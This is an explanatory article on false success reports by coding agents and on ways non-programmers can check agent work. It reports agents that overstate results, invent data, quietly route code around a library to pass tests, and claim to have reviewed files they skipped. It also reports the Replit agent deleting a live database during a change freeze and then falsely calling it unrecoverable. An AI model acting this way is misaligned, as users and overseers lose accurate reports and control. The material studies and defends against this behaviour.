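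Eighteen runs are too few to estimate rates precisely. An agent with no mismatches in 18 independent runs could still have a true mismatch rate of up to about 15%. If Gemini CLI and Claude Code had the same true rate, a gap at least as wide as the one observed between them would occur by chance about 40% of the time.

Comparing an agent's report with its command log also catches only some false reports. Dhuri checked agents' final messages against hidden tests and initially flagged 15 as claiming more than the code delivered. Dhuri later withdrew two of these, one of them after first confirming it, because its message had opened by saying that the functions were not yet written. Of the remaining 13, 11 were the Codex steps that passed fewer than half of the hidden tests. In all 288 steps where Dhuri could read the tool calls of Claude Code and Codex, the agent had run a test suite before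 its final message. A check for agents that claim success without running tests would therefore have missed those 11 Codex steps.

The withdrawn flags show that even a careful reader makes mistakes with such messages, and any single reviewer's count may be off by a similar margin.

The measured rate of misreporting can depend as much on the question reviewers are given as on the agent. In *AgentLens*, a language model plays the user in 16 scenarios drawn from interviews with programmers and from anonymised usage data. Each scenario runs once with a relaxed user and once with an irritable one, which gives 32 sessions per agent. GPT-5.4 then reviews each session several times, each time for a different aspect of quality. In the published reviews of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the number of sessions with a misleading report varied with the aspect being reviewed.

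| Aspect under review | What the reviews noted | Sessions out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the end result | Unreliable checking or reporting | 7 |
| Avoidable failures along the way | Overstated checks, or checks that nobody could confirm | 13 |
| How pleasant the agent was to work with | Inaccurate, overstated or poorly evidenced claims about the work | 16 |

The same 32 sessions give a misreporting rate of 22%, 41% or 50%. The 22% figure comes from reviews that focus on the finished work, where a false statement about a test matters less if the code is good. The 50% figure comes from reviews that focus on whether the user could trust the agent, and it includes claims that merely lacked enough evidence.

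*AgentSWE*, the audit of agents that build other agents, has a similar spread of figures. Its nine contradicted reports are 22.5% of those that claimed completion, but only about 15% of all 61 final reports. In a separate set of tasks, the researchers checked what the finished agents said about their own work and found a contradiction in 13 of 33 runs (39%), counting a run if any of its test cases contained one.

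Some researchers count only failed runs. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined 1,730 failures in tau2-bench, a test in which agents handle simulated customer service requests. The share in which the agent still signalled success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. In AppWorld, a test of agents that operate everyday apps, the share was 75.8%. These are not coding sessions, and the figures indicate how likely a user is to hear about a failure when one occurs, not how often agents fail.

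### Why these figures do not rank models

Transluce also published its overselling rates by model. All the models in this part of the data are versions of Claude.

| Model | SWE-chat sessions | Any overselling |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 37 | 62.2% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 101 | 54.5% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 487 | 39.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 166 | 34.3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 3,741 | 34.5% |
| Opus 4.7 | 46 | 17.4% |

Transluce warns against comparing the models in the table, because each one worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. Newer and larger models may oversell less, but the differences in rates could also come from the work that developers gave each model. Small samples are only part of the problem. With 46 sessions, the true rate for Opus 4.7 could plausibly lie anywhere from 9% to 31%, which is still below the rate for Opus 4.6.

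Session length alone could produce large differences. Suppose every report has a 5% chance of overselling, whichever model wrote it. A session with 3 reports would then have a 14% chance of including at least one that oversells, and a session with 20 reports would have a 64% chance. A model that developers use for long jobs would look much worse than one they use for quick fixes.

Individual users can also distort the results. Transluce used the same method to look for agents that weakened checks on their own work, for instance by switching off tests, and found severe cases in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions. Almost half of these cases came from one developer's sessions, possibly because that developer had written detailed review rules, which gave the agents more rules to break. With the same judge and rubric, overselling was six times as common in SWE-chat as in Transluce's own sessions. Differences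 in users, projects and working habits may explain much of that gap.

Even when the task is identical, a test measures the model together with its harness. In two of Parikh's scenarios, a user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted. Gemini 3.5 Flash went along without mentioning the contradiction in 3 of 6 replies in the Gemini CLI harness and in all 6 in OpenCode. In *AgentLens*, Kimi K2.6 came last by a wide margin, but according to the reviews, most of its failed tool calls came from a fault at the company that relayed its requests.

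The judge may also favour models from its own company. AgentLens compared the verdicts of GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same pairs of sessions, in which those two models had done the work. The judges picked different winners in 23% of the comparisons, and in 18% each judge favoured its own company's model. About half of this bias came from the scores for pleasantness, the most subjective category, so it may be weaker for factual questions about a log. Nearly all the responses in SWE-chat come from Claude models, and Transluce's main judge was also a Claude model, so if this preference carries over, the 34.7% figure is too low.

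The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks. One fails 10 and claims success in 8 of them, while the other fails 50 and claims success in 20. The first agent misreports 80% of its failures and the second 40%, so the first looks twice as bad. But the first misreports only 8% of all its tasks, compared with 20% for the second. Someone deciding which agent to use would care about the rate across all tasks, while someone who has just been told that a very hard task is complete might care more about the rate among failures.

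Transluce suggests that a fair comparison would replay the same tasks with different agents. AgentLens does this on a small scale, and also ran one model, GLM-5.1, five times to see how stable the results were. The model's overall score had a standard deviation of only about 1 point out of 100, but in 16 of the 32 sessions, the agent passed the automatic checks in some runs and failed them in others. A count of false reports depends on individual outcomes like these, so a difference of a few sessions out of 32 does not show that one agent is more honest than another.

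## Users who cannot read the code

Most of the sessions behind these counts came from developers. They could open the code whenever a report looked wrong, yet they seem to have let many overstated reports pass. The analyst in the orders example can check only the parts of a review that require knowledge of the orders but no programming.

### What a programmer's review consists of

A programmer reviewing an agent's work does roughly four things. The table lists what each would have revealed in the orders example and what the analyst can do instead.

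| What a programmer does | What it reveals in the orders example | What the analyst can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the script or the diff | The script looks for "Euro", but the file contains "EUR" | See that the file changed |
| Judges the method | The script bypasses the step tool and saves over the original file | Read the agent's own description of the method |
| Runs the tests and asks what they would catch | Nobody wrote a test, and a trial run on one €100 order returns 100 instead of 110 | Look at the dashboard |
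| Inspects the log | The step tool failed, and the script printed nothing | Scroll through commands and error messages |

She can't rely on the agent's description, because the agent also wrote the false report. She can look at the dashboard, but $95,000 looks as plausible there as the correct $97,000. Because every order in the example has the same amount, she could notice that the $5,000 drop exactly matches the value of the 50 cancelled orders, so the conversion did not change the total. With a thousand different amounts, that match would not stand out. She could check the totals without reading code, but people rarely do that unless they already doubt the figure.

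Three problems keep her from finding the error. She does not understand the script's code. She does not know what to ask for, such as a count of the orders the script changed or a copy of the old file. And she has no reason to ask, because she does not know that anything went wrong. Solving one of these problems would not solve the others. For example, a clear explanation would help her understand the script, but she would ask for one only if the total looked wrong.

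### Not understanding the code

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) measured how well people understand code that an agent wrote for them. They asked 54 computer science students to build a small website for playing a variant of tic-tac-toe. Half the students had an agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Each student then answered 12 questions about their own code and extended the website with only the chatbot to help. The researchers had not told them about these tasks beforehand.

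The agent group finished the website faster and more accurately, but scored lower on the questions by more than 0.8 standard deviations, which is conventionally a large effect. In the extension task, the agent group did only slightly better than the chatbot group. Balepur and colleagues think the agent group started from better code but understood it less, and that these two effects roughly cancelled out.

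When they used the agent, students who did badly on a background-knowledge quiz submitted websites as good as those of the strongest students, but understood their own sites less well. A working website is therefore weak evidence that the person who submitted it could repair it.

The six students who let the agent's edits through without looking answered 62% of the questions correctly, compared with 78% for the seven who accepted changes file by file. The seven had also done better on the background quiz, 71% against 60%, so skill may explain part of the difference. They still scored below the chatbot group's average.

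These students had 5.4 years of coding experience on average, so someone with none would presumably understand even less. However, some of the questions tested only whether students remembered what their files contained, which a reviewer can look up. The agent group also did not do clearly worse on questions about how the website would behave if a piece of code changed, which are the closest to what a reviewer has to work out.

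Students who used the agent rated their own understanding lower, but students in both groups liked the idea of using an agent. Even the chatbot group rated their preference for an agent in future tasks at 3.9 out of 5, compared with 2.7 for the chatbot.

### Not knowing what to ask for

The clearest evidence on this gap concerns security, because a program can do everything its user asked for and still be easy to attack. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava et al., 2022) found in an experiment that people with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. The assistant used an early OpenAI model called Codex, not the current agent of that name.

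Other studies support only part of this result. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of them. In an experiment with 58 students, an assistant increased critical security bugs by less than 10%. In another, with 25 students and professionals, an assistant made code more secure on complex problems but made no significant difference on simple ones.

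Mousavi and colleagues ran an experiment in which 44 professional developers each did one task with GitHub Copilot and one without AI. One task was to set up an encrypted connection to a server, and the other was to let a program read a user's Gmail account with the user's permission. The researchers told participants that their code would be evaluated for security. On the Gmail task, which was harder, 20 of 22 developers with Copilot produced working code, compared with 10 of 22 without it. None of the programs, with or without Copilot, was fully secure.

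Most developers did not realise this. Only 4 of the 44 said their connection was insecure, and 7 said so about the Gmail task. Copilot made no significant difference to these judgements, so the overconfidence that Perry and colleagues observed is not limited to people who use AI.

Only two developers deliberately raised security with Copilot. To find out what the others had missed, the researchers reopened the saved conversations and added one general request, which a non-programmer could have typed, to review the code and improve its security. Copilot then corrected 13 of the 14 connections that used an outdated encryption standard or specified none. It also repaired 42% of those that failed to check whether they had reached the right server.

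That is encouraging, but the request did not reveal every flaw. In the Gmail task, Copilot warned about passwords and tokens stored without protection but did not mention three other flaws that were in every program. A user who could not read the code would probably have taken the answer as a complete review. The experiment used GPT-4o, which is well behind current models, and newer ones may add more protections without being asked. However, *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), which draws on interviews and observations of 15 professional engineers, concluded that assistants leave out security constraints unless someone explicitly asks for them.

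### Not knowing that anything went wrong

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) describes an agent that could not read its source data, so it made up plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning it. The spreadsheet would have looked ordinary to anyone who opened it.

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested people in a similar position to the analyst. They recruited ten marketing and sales professionals with no professional experience in programming or data science, and showed them eight analyses of sales data that a language model had produced. The participants saw only a plain-language account of the methods and results, which the researchers had corrected where needed to match the code. Every task carried a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three best performers earned $6 on top of the $8 fee.

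No flaw was obvious to all ten participants, and each of them missed some serious ones. Many flaws required no technical knowledge to spot. The AI ignored holidays when explaining sudden peaks in sales, and most participants did not object. In another task, it was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000, and half the participants noticed.

In a second survey, Virk and Liu divided the accounts into clearly separated steps, and eight of nine participants spotted the pricing flaw. When the accounts also listed alternative methods under each step, only four of nine did, perhaps because the extra technical detail distracted them. The groups were too small to show which format is best. Participants might also have caught more with their own data than with a fictional company's. But they had warnings, a reward and an accurate account of the code, which users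 of a coding agent often lack.

Participants noticed wrong steps more easily than missing ones. This is a problem because omitted steps, such as filters, are among the common failures of AI data analysis listed in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026). *MUSE* (2026) describes a system that warns users about the mistakes of data science agents, and reports that 56% of the mistakes were unchecked assumptions about how the data were organised. The agent in the orders example made this kind of mistake with the currency column. Users of MUSE paid relatively little attention to warnings about how the agent had interpreted the data. They revised the work after two of these warnings and asked a question about one.

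Programming skill reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python used a coding agent to complete six short tasks. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a planted defect that the visible checks did not catch. One of these tasks was to add up a club member's charges and refunds, and the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The table shows how far participants got in the 71 attempts with a usable result.

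| What participants did | Attempts out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked anything beyond the compulsory test | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, for a total of 28, or 39%. Nearly everyone checked something, but many checks could not have exposed the defect. Running the supplied example again, or asking the agent to check its own code, would not necessarily have revealed the missing refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have revealed them, because the balance should then be zero. In five attempts, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it.

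Participants who missed a defect were usually confident in their solution, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 unsuccessful attempts. Success rose with self-rated skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate and 57% for advanced programmers, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

A visible error made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task with an obvious failure. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Only six people were in the second group, so Dissanayake and colleagues call this result suggestive. If it holds, an agent that is usually right could make its users less likely to notice when it is wrong.

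Similar lapses occur outside programming. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people used an agent that operates a computer for them. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical errors, the person and the agent together got the wrong result in 16 of 31 attempts. The rate ranged from 1 in 9 on one task to 10 in 12 on another.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was testing Replit, a platform where people build software by describing it to an agent. He relied on the agent both to do the work and to report what it had done. Fortune (2025) reported that the project was under a "code and action freeze", meant to prevent any change to the live system. According to SFist (2025), Lemkin had also told the agent to show all proposed changes before making them. The agent deleted the live database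 anyway, along with data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

Lemkin already had reason to distrust the agent. Tom's Hardware quotes earlier complaints about overwritten code, lies and made-up data. The Register's report, available in the AI Incident Database as *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025), also describes faked data.

On the ninth day, Lemkin found the database gone and confronted the agent, which admitted deleting it. The agent then said that it had destroyed all versions of the database, so a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, was impossible. The Stack observed that Lemkin seemed to believe this, although according to Replit's documentation a rollback also reversed database changes. Lemkin later wrote, in a post that LatestLY reprinted, that the rollback had worked.

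Much of this account comes from Lemkin's posts and screenshots, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted live data. The agent also wrote that it had panicked when its queries returned nothing. That explanation is weak evidence of the cause, just like the confession of the agent that deleted PocketOS's database.

The false statement that the data could not be recovered could have done more lasting harm than the deletion, since a user who believed it might have given up on data that still existed. Lemkin disproved it by trying the rollback, which did not require reading code. Lemkin told Fortune that they would challenge such a statement next time, but a challenge alone might only have produced another unsupported answer.

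Masad responded with automatic separation of test and live databases, better rollbacks and a planned mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making them. The planned mode suggests that the freeze had been an instruction to the agent, not a technical barrier.

### A healthcare platform built without reading the code

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* describes an operator who relied on barriers as well as instructions. Over six months, coding agents built her a platform that a healthcare practice uses for scheduling, payroll and help with note-taking. The study draws on two interviews with her and on the project's records.

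She left the programming and most of the technical review to agents, but kept three decisions for herself. She approved or revised the plan for each feature before an agent built it. She decided which lessons from past failures to add to the rulebook that the main agent re-read at the start of every session. She also tried every change in a private test copy, and it went live only if she approved it. Folder permissions and the system's design kept live data out of the agents' reach, so an agent could not have deleted it the way Replit's agent did.

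Before she saw a change, automatic tests ran on it and a second agent reviewed it without seeing the first agent's conversation. For difficult decisions, she could ask models from several companies the same question without showing any of them the others' answers. Because a test could pass without being able to detect a particular fault, she had the fault recreated and confirmed that the test failed.

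This worked better for things she could see, such as a page or a scheduling workflow, than for backups, audits and other background functions, where she depended on software to check other software. Several backup monitors confirmed only that intermediate steps had run, not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure.

Another report's pass rate counted only the checks that returned a result. If 13 of 20 checks passed, 2 failed and 5 never ran, the report would show 13 out of 15, or 87%, although only 65% of all the checks had passed. The percentage could rise if more checks stopped running.

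In the most serious incident, a monitor with permission to act misidentified a long-running but legitimate job as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations. The operator could have prevented this without reading the code by requiring her own approval before any automatic repair, as she already did for changes to the live system.

To test how much her checks covered, the study compared them with four outside security references that nobody had consulted while building the checks. The checks covered 69 of the 84 items (82%). This suggests that a person without training can build up a broad set of checks by learning from failures. It does not show that the platform is secure, since a check can exist and still miss the problem, as the backup monitors did. The references are also public, so the models that built the checks may have learned them in training.

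The case covers one operator and has no comparison group, so it cannot show that her method produced fewer defects than others. She also helped to create the system, so the account may be too favourable. The builder and the reviewing agents came from the same family of models and may miss the same errors. Still, most of the recorded failures were in the checks she used in place of her own judgement.

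### The other side

She could not have built the platform alone, and many non-developers report the same gain. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 54 non-developers, 54 novices and 54 professional developers, all of whom practised "vibe coding", which means building software by describing it to an AI and judging the result mainly by running it. The typical non-developer agreed strongly that this let them build software they could not have built otherwise, while the typical professional was neutral.

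The three groups had similar views of the code's quality, including that it tended to look correct while hiding deeper problems. But non-developers were more likely to give up on fixing an error because they couldn't understand the code. The only people who reported never checking code before using it were non-developers.

Professionals do not always check AI-generated code either. About 45% of those in the survey said they did. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) observed 13 experienced developers at work and found that nine carefully reviewed every change. The difference between the groups may also depend less on job title than on practice. When Fawzy and colleagues accounted for how much people used AI and how much they coded without it, group no longer predicted how often they checked. People who coded more on their own checked more often. The survey answers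 are self-reported, and the categories are loose. Of 96 people who classified themselves twice, four weeks apart, 25 gave a different answer the second time.

The wider literature is of limited help in weighing the gains against the risks. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of 101 blogs, forum posts and similar sources, warns of people who can build software but cannot debug it. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026) reviewed 175 sources and rated the evidence on short-term productivity, code quality and defects as weak. Only nine of them reported on code quality in the long term, when a program that nobody understands would probably cause the most trouble.

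People who know their subject can also catch errors that a programmer would miss. Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues (2026), in *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, watched ten biologists use Claude Science, Anthropic's agent for scientific work, on their own tissue images. One of the two who rated their comfort with coding 1 out of 5 said the work would have been impossible without such a tool, but also saw that the agent's check of cell boundaries should have included more of the markers that identify cells.

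Another biologist, who was comfortable with code, knew that a marker had not worked in the experiment and so could confirm that the agent was right to flag it as unreliable. A programmer could not have learned of the failure from the script. The researchers, who specialise in visualisation and human-computer interaction, said that they could not judge the science.

All ten biologists inspected images, and all said they would not trust a result they couldn't see, even with a full explanation and the code. Having images to inspect may be why they appear to have fared better than Virk and Liu's marketing professionals, who had only text about a fictional company. But Hugie and colleagues did not compare the biologists with programmers or count the errors they missed, so the study shows only that expert knowledge can help.

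Experts can also use their knowledge to explain away an error. One biologist's agent chose an unsuitable method for drawing cell boundaries. The biologist opened the output in an image viewer, saw unusually large cells and decided that the tissue simply contained big cells. In the questionnaire after the session, the same biologist named large cells as a reason to question a result.

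## Checking the result instead of the report

The biologist who concluded that the tissue simply contained big cells was looking at the right image, but had not decided beforehand what a correct one should show. Writing down an expected number in advance makes a mismatch harder to explain away. People who cannot read code can often do this, because they know their data and what they asked for.

### From claims to evidence

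The agent's message is what the user wants to test, so it cannot also serve as the evidence. A user can compare it with the files and the session log in four steps:

1. List the claims in the message, and add anything from the request that the message leaves out.
2. For each claim, write down what it would leave behind if it were true, such as a number of rows, a changed value or an entry in the log.
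3. Look for that evidence in the files or the log without going through the agent that did the work.
4. Mark the claim as confirmed, contradicted or, if neither the files nor the log settles it, unsupported.

Both sources are necessary because, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out, an agent can take harmful steps and still reach a correct final state. A script that converted every order properly might also have uploaded the customer list, and only the log would show the upload.

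Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) automated a procedure of this kind in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to track February's spending and update a savings report, and the agent replies only that it has updated the report. Their checking program, Sauron, found an Amazon total of $1,147 in the saved report and $1,832.48 in the account data that the agent had retrieved. The error appeared only when Sauron compared the report with the log. Sauron also checks each of its findings against the source before relying on it.

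The researchers tested the program by planting faults in runs of a simulated personal assistant and pairing each of the 637 faulty versions with a clean one. The table compares Sauron with a simpler language-model judge called Autorubric.

| Checker and what it could inspect | Planted faults detected | Clean runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Autorubric, agent's reply only | 51% | 68% |
| Autorubric, reply and full log | 84% | 13% |
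| Sauron, reply, files and log | 97% | 2% |

When Autorubric judged from the reply alone, it flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones. Giving it the full log helped a great deal, but not enough for faults where the agent's action had left the files unchanged, as the script did with the euro orders. Autorubric still flagged the clean versions of these runs more often than the faulty ones, while Sauron separated them perfectly.

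All the runs came from one model, Claude Opus 4.8, doing one kind of work. Each task came with a list of criteria, about 26 on average in the main test, so Sauron did not have to work out what to check. A user who has only the agent's closing message has to write that list first.

An independent check can also catch false reports that looked well supported. In *WebAnything* (2026), an agent that rebuilt websites reported no broken images after checking 25 pages of one site. A separate checker found broken images on three archive pages. The file fingerprints matched, so both had examined the same 626 files. In a case from *VeriCUA* (2026), a user asked for one video and the agent recorded three clips. Two automatic judges passed the run, but a third rejected it after reading the list of stored recordings.

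### The orders example, checked

In the orders example, the agent told the analyst that it had removed the 50 cancelled orders and converted the 200 euro orders to dollars. If both claims are true, the file has 950 rows, each euro order has gone from 100 to 110, and the dashboard shows $97,000. She can work out that total before the agent starts, because the uncancelled orders come to $75,000 and €20,000, and 75,000 + 20,000 × 1.10 = 97,000. A figure computed separately to check processing is called a control total.

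| Check | Expected | Found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows in the file | 950 | 950 | passes |
| Euro orders with a changed amount | 200 | 0 | fails |
| Control total | $97,000 | $95,000 | fails |

The work would have passed a check of the row count alone, because converting an amount does not add or remove a row. The count would also be correct if the agent had deleted the wrong 50 orders, so the analyst should also filter the file for cancelled orders and confirm that there are none.

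She can now mark the removal as confirmed, although the agent never verified it, and the conversion as contradicted. If the agent had also reported checking the new total, she would have marked that claim as unsupported, because the log contains no such check.

The analyst can do most of this in a spreadsheet. The row count and the control total need only a filter, a sum and one multiplication. To test the conversion, she can add up the euro orders before and after it, taking the old amounts from a snapshot or the shop's export. The sum should rise from 20,000 to 22,000, but it stays at 20,000. According to Hugie and colleagues, an earlier study of 22 analysts who checked AI-generated work found that those less comfortable with code either read the explanations or went back to the original data. In this case, only checking the data would have exposed the error.

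Counting the changed orders one by one is harder, because someone has to match the old and new files by order number. The analyst can ask a colleague or a new agent session to do it, but the answer is another claim, so she should also ask for the number of euro orders compared and a few order numbers with their old and new amounts. If the new agent also searches for "Euro" instead of "EUR", it will report that it compared 0 orders, and she will know that the check did not work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends that a checker state what it checked and where, because checkers often have the same information as the agent whose work they check and therefore make the same mistakes.

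General data quality checks can't replace these specific ones. *DataCanvas-EDU* (2026) describes an agent that generates practice data for business courses, then reads the exported file and checks its row count, field types, identifiers, ranges, categories and missing values. An analyst could request the same checks for any file, but the orders would pass every one, since 100 is an ordinary amount and "EUR" is an ordinary currency code.

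Many people check less than this. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) sorted researchers' descriptions of how they check AI-generated code. In 52.8% of them, the researcher ran the code to see whether it worked without errors, a check that the agent's script also passed. In 22.5%, the researcher inspected the output, and in only 7.5% the researcher compared it with a known result.

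### Tests

Programmers usually check software with tests, small programs that run the code and compare the outcome with what it should be. Agents write and run such tests themselves. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examined ten agents on command-line tasks. The agents checked their first complete solution 99.5% of the time, but their checks caught only 61% of the wrong ones. The solution was wrong in 93% of the cases where a check showed an error, but right in only 52% of the cases where it showed none.

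The 52% is so low partly because many first solutions to these tasks were wrong. If 90 of 100 solutions were right, a check with the same error rates would pass about 81 of the 90 and about 4 of the 10 wrong ones. About 95% of the solutions that passed would then be right, a modest gain over the 90% that were right before any check.

An agent's tests can also miss what matters most to the user. *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a social app for which Claude Code had written 154 tests. They covered logging in, commenting, bookmarks and much else, but not posting, the app's main purpose.

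Tests written by someone else solve this problem but can cause another. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked GitHub's Copilot agent to rebuild an interactive data table for a different web framework. They gave it the working original as the specification and asked for a library, a set of components that other programs can use. They also had 222 tests, all of which the original passed. The tests operated the table in a browser, through a small demonstration page that used the library.

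The researchers ran the agent 18 times, nine with Claude Opus 4.7 and nine with GPT-5.5. In a third of the runs, the agent had no access to the tests. In another third, it could run them, and its instructions called them a development aid and not the goal. In the rest, it could run them but did not get that warning. When the agent had access, it saw the names of the tests and which ones passed, but never their code.

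Ma and colleagues then checked whether the demonstration page used the library or its own copy of the code for four of the table's functions: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and moving around with the keyboard.

| Access to the tests | Runs | Tests passed, out of 222 | Runs in which the page bypassed the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 148 to 189 | 0 |
| Yes, with the warning | 6 | 221 or 222 in five runs, 161 in one | 2 |
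| Yes, without the warning | 6 | 221 or 222 | 5 |

Without the tests, the agent built real but unfinished libraries. With them, it nearly always got the table to behave correctly, but in 7 of 12 runs at least one function worked only on the demonstration page. In those runs, the library contained an unused version of that function or none at all. The run that scored 161 fits the pattern, because the agent had access to the tests but never ran them, and it built a proper library.

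None of this appeared in the closing messages. In one run with GPT-5.5, the agent wrote a single 1,758-line file and no library, but reported that it had delivered reusable parts for sorting, selection and resizing.

Ma and colleagues confirmed their findings by disabling parts of the library and running the tests again. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed with the library's resizing code switched off, so the tests had never exercised that code. In a Claude run where the page did use the library, the same change made 12 of the 29 fail. A user who cannot read code can ask for this check, as the operator of the healthcare platform did when she had faults recreated to see whether her tests would fail.

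The study covers one task and two models. A user who wanted only a working table would have been better off with the tests. In four of the Claude runs, the agent passed all 222 tests and still routed all four functions through the library. But the user had asked for a library, and no test checked for one. The agent seems to have treated the tests as the definition of the task.

A control total could have the same effect. If the analyst tells the agent that the dashboard must show $97,000, the agent could reach that total by adding $2,000 to a single dollar order. The row count and the total would both match. She would catch this only by checking the euro orders separately, so it makes sense to keep at least one check hidden from the agent.

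### A second agent as reviewer

A user who cannot judge the work might ask another agent to judge it. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested this as part of a larger study of agents that work unsupervised. They built 280 chains of 20 requests each from the history of 140 open-source projects. An agent received the requests one at a time, each in a new conversation, and worked on the code left from the previous request. Hidden tests graded the project after every request, but the agent never saw the results.

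Cuadron and Gupta gave the chains to ten models. When the code had already passed its tests, the next request succeeded about 95% of the time. But only 51% of chains ended with a project that passed every test, and individual models ranged from 39% to 67%. In 39% of chains, the agent completed all 20 requests without a mistake. That is about what we would expect if each request independently had a 5% chance of failing, since 0.95²⁰ is roughly 36%.

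However, one mistake made later ones more likely. A request that started from broken code failed about twice as often as one that started from sound code. This was partly because the requests that follow a mistake tend to be harder, but the same requests failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often when the researchers started them from the original developers' code. Agents built on agent-written code almost as successfully as on human code, provided it had passed the hidden tests.

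The agents' own tests were almost no help in predicting which submissions would fail. The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions. Of the submissions that had just passed the agent's own tests, 8.3% failed the hidden tests for that request, compared with 8.6% of all submissions.

Cuadron and Gupta then asked the same ten models to review finished work. Each model was given 1,090 pairs, each with one correct and one wrong implementation of the same request, both written by the same model. The models could write and run their own tests. Their verdicts were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

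| Reviewers | Wrong work accepted | Correct work rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, GLM and Kimi models (seven) | 77% to 95% | 1% to 8% |
| GPT models (three) | 40% to 55% | 41% to 58% |

The strict reviewers were hardly better than the lenient ones at telling correct work from wrong work, because they rejected both at about the same rate. They also accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, but only 37% to 52% of other models'.

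These results may be somewhat too harsh on the reviewers. Another model re-examined the 4,787 failures in the chains and attributed 795 of them, about 17%, to hidden tests that were stricter than the request or conflicted with it. If the same share of the "wrong" implementations in the review were acceptable, the best of the lenient reviewers would still have accepted more than 70% of the ones that were actually wrong. The pairs were also hard cases, since an agent had already submitted each wrong implementation as finished.

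Sauron, also a language-model checker, agreed with human graders on all but 65 of 2,586 criteria. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but Sauron also had a narrower question to answer. It checked whether a particular total matched a particular record, while the reviewers in the chain study had to judge whether a whole piece of work was correct, which includes thinking of everything that could be wrong with it. An analyst who asks a second agent "Did the other agent do this correctly?" is asking the harder kind of question. "How many euro orders have an amount different from the one in the export?" is much easier to answer, and she can check the answer.

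The reviewer may also skip part of the work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents using twelve models to review sets of files small enough to fit in each model's context window. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent read no distinctive line from at least one file. In 80.4% of these incomplete reviews, it claimed to have read everything or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as those that had read something from every file. A short program can detect skipped files by comparing the list of files with the log, without judging the quality of the review.

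A second agent can raise useful objections, but the software that calls it can also go wrong. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, had a model from another company review the work in a small sample of 20 programming turns, and it produced an important finding in eight. Their software also had faults that made it count a review as complete when the reviewer had received only part of the material or had ended with an error. A user who saw "review passed" could not have detected either problem.

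Outside information helped more reliably. When Cuadron and Gupta told an agent after each failed request that verification had failed, and let it try one repair, the share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. However, the share of chains in which the agent broke something that had worked also rose, by 3 to 9 percentage points. With two of the models, naming the failing tests once helped as much as about three rounds of saying only that verification had failed. The analyst should therefore tell the agent that all 200 euro amounts are unchanged, rather than just that the total is wrong. She should do this before asking for the next change, because a later step might build on the unconverted amounts.

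### Approving effects instead of commands

Many harnesses ask the user to approve a command before it runs, but the prompt usually shows the text of the command, which may not reveal what it does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears old build files and rebuilds a program. In one project it deletes only the build folder, but in another it also deletes the source code and the git history, because a settings file in the project determines what the command deletes. Users approve 93% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic figures cited in the paper.

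Their system, Caper, runs the command before anyone approves it. It takes a snapshot of the agent's isolated environment, switches off the network, executes the command and withholds the output from the agent. It then condenses a trace of everything the command did into a short summary of the files that changed, attempted network connections, passwords or keys that the command read, and the text it printed. For small text files, the summary includes a diff. Another language model compares the summary with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the new state, and if it refuses, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

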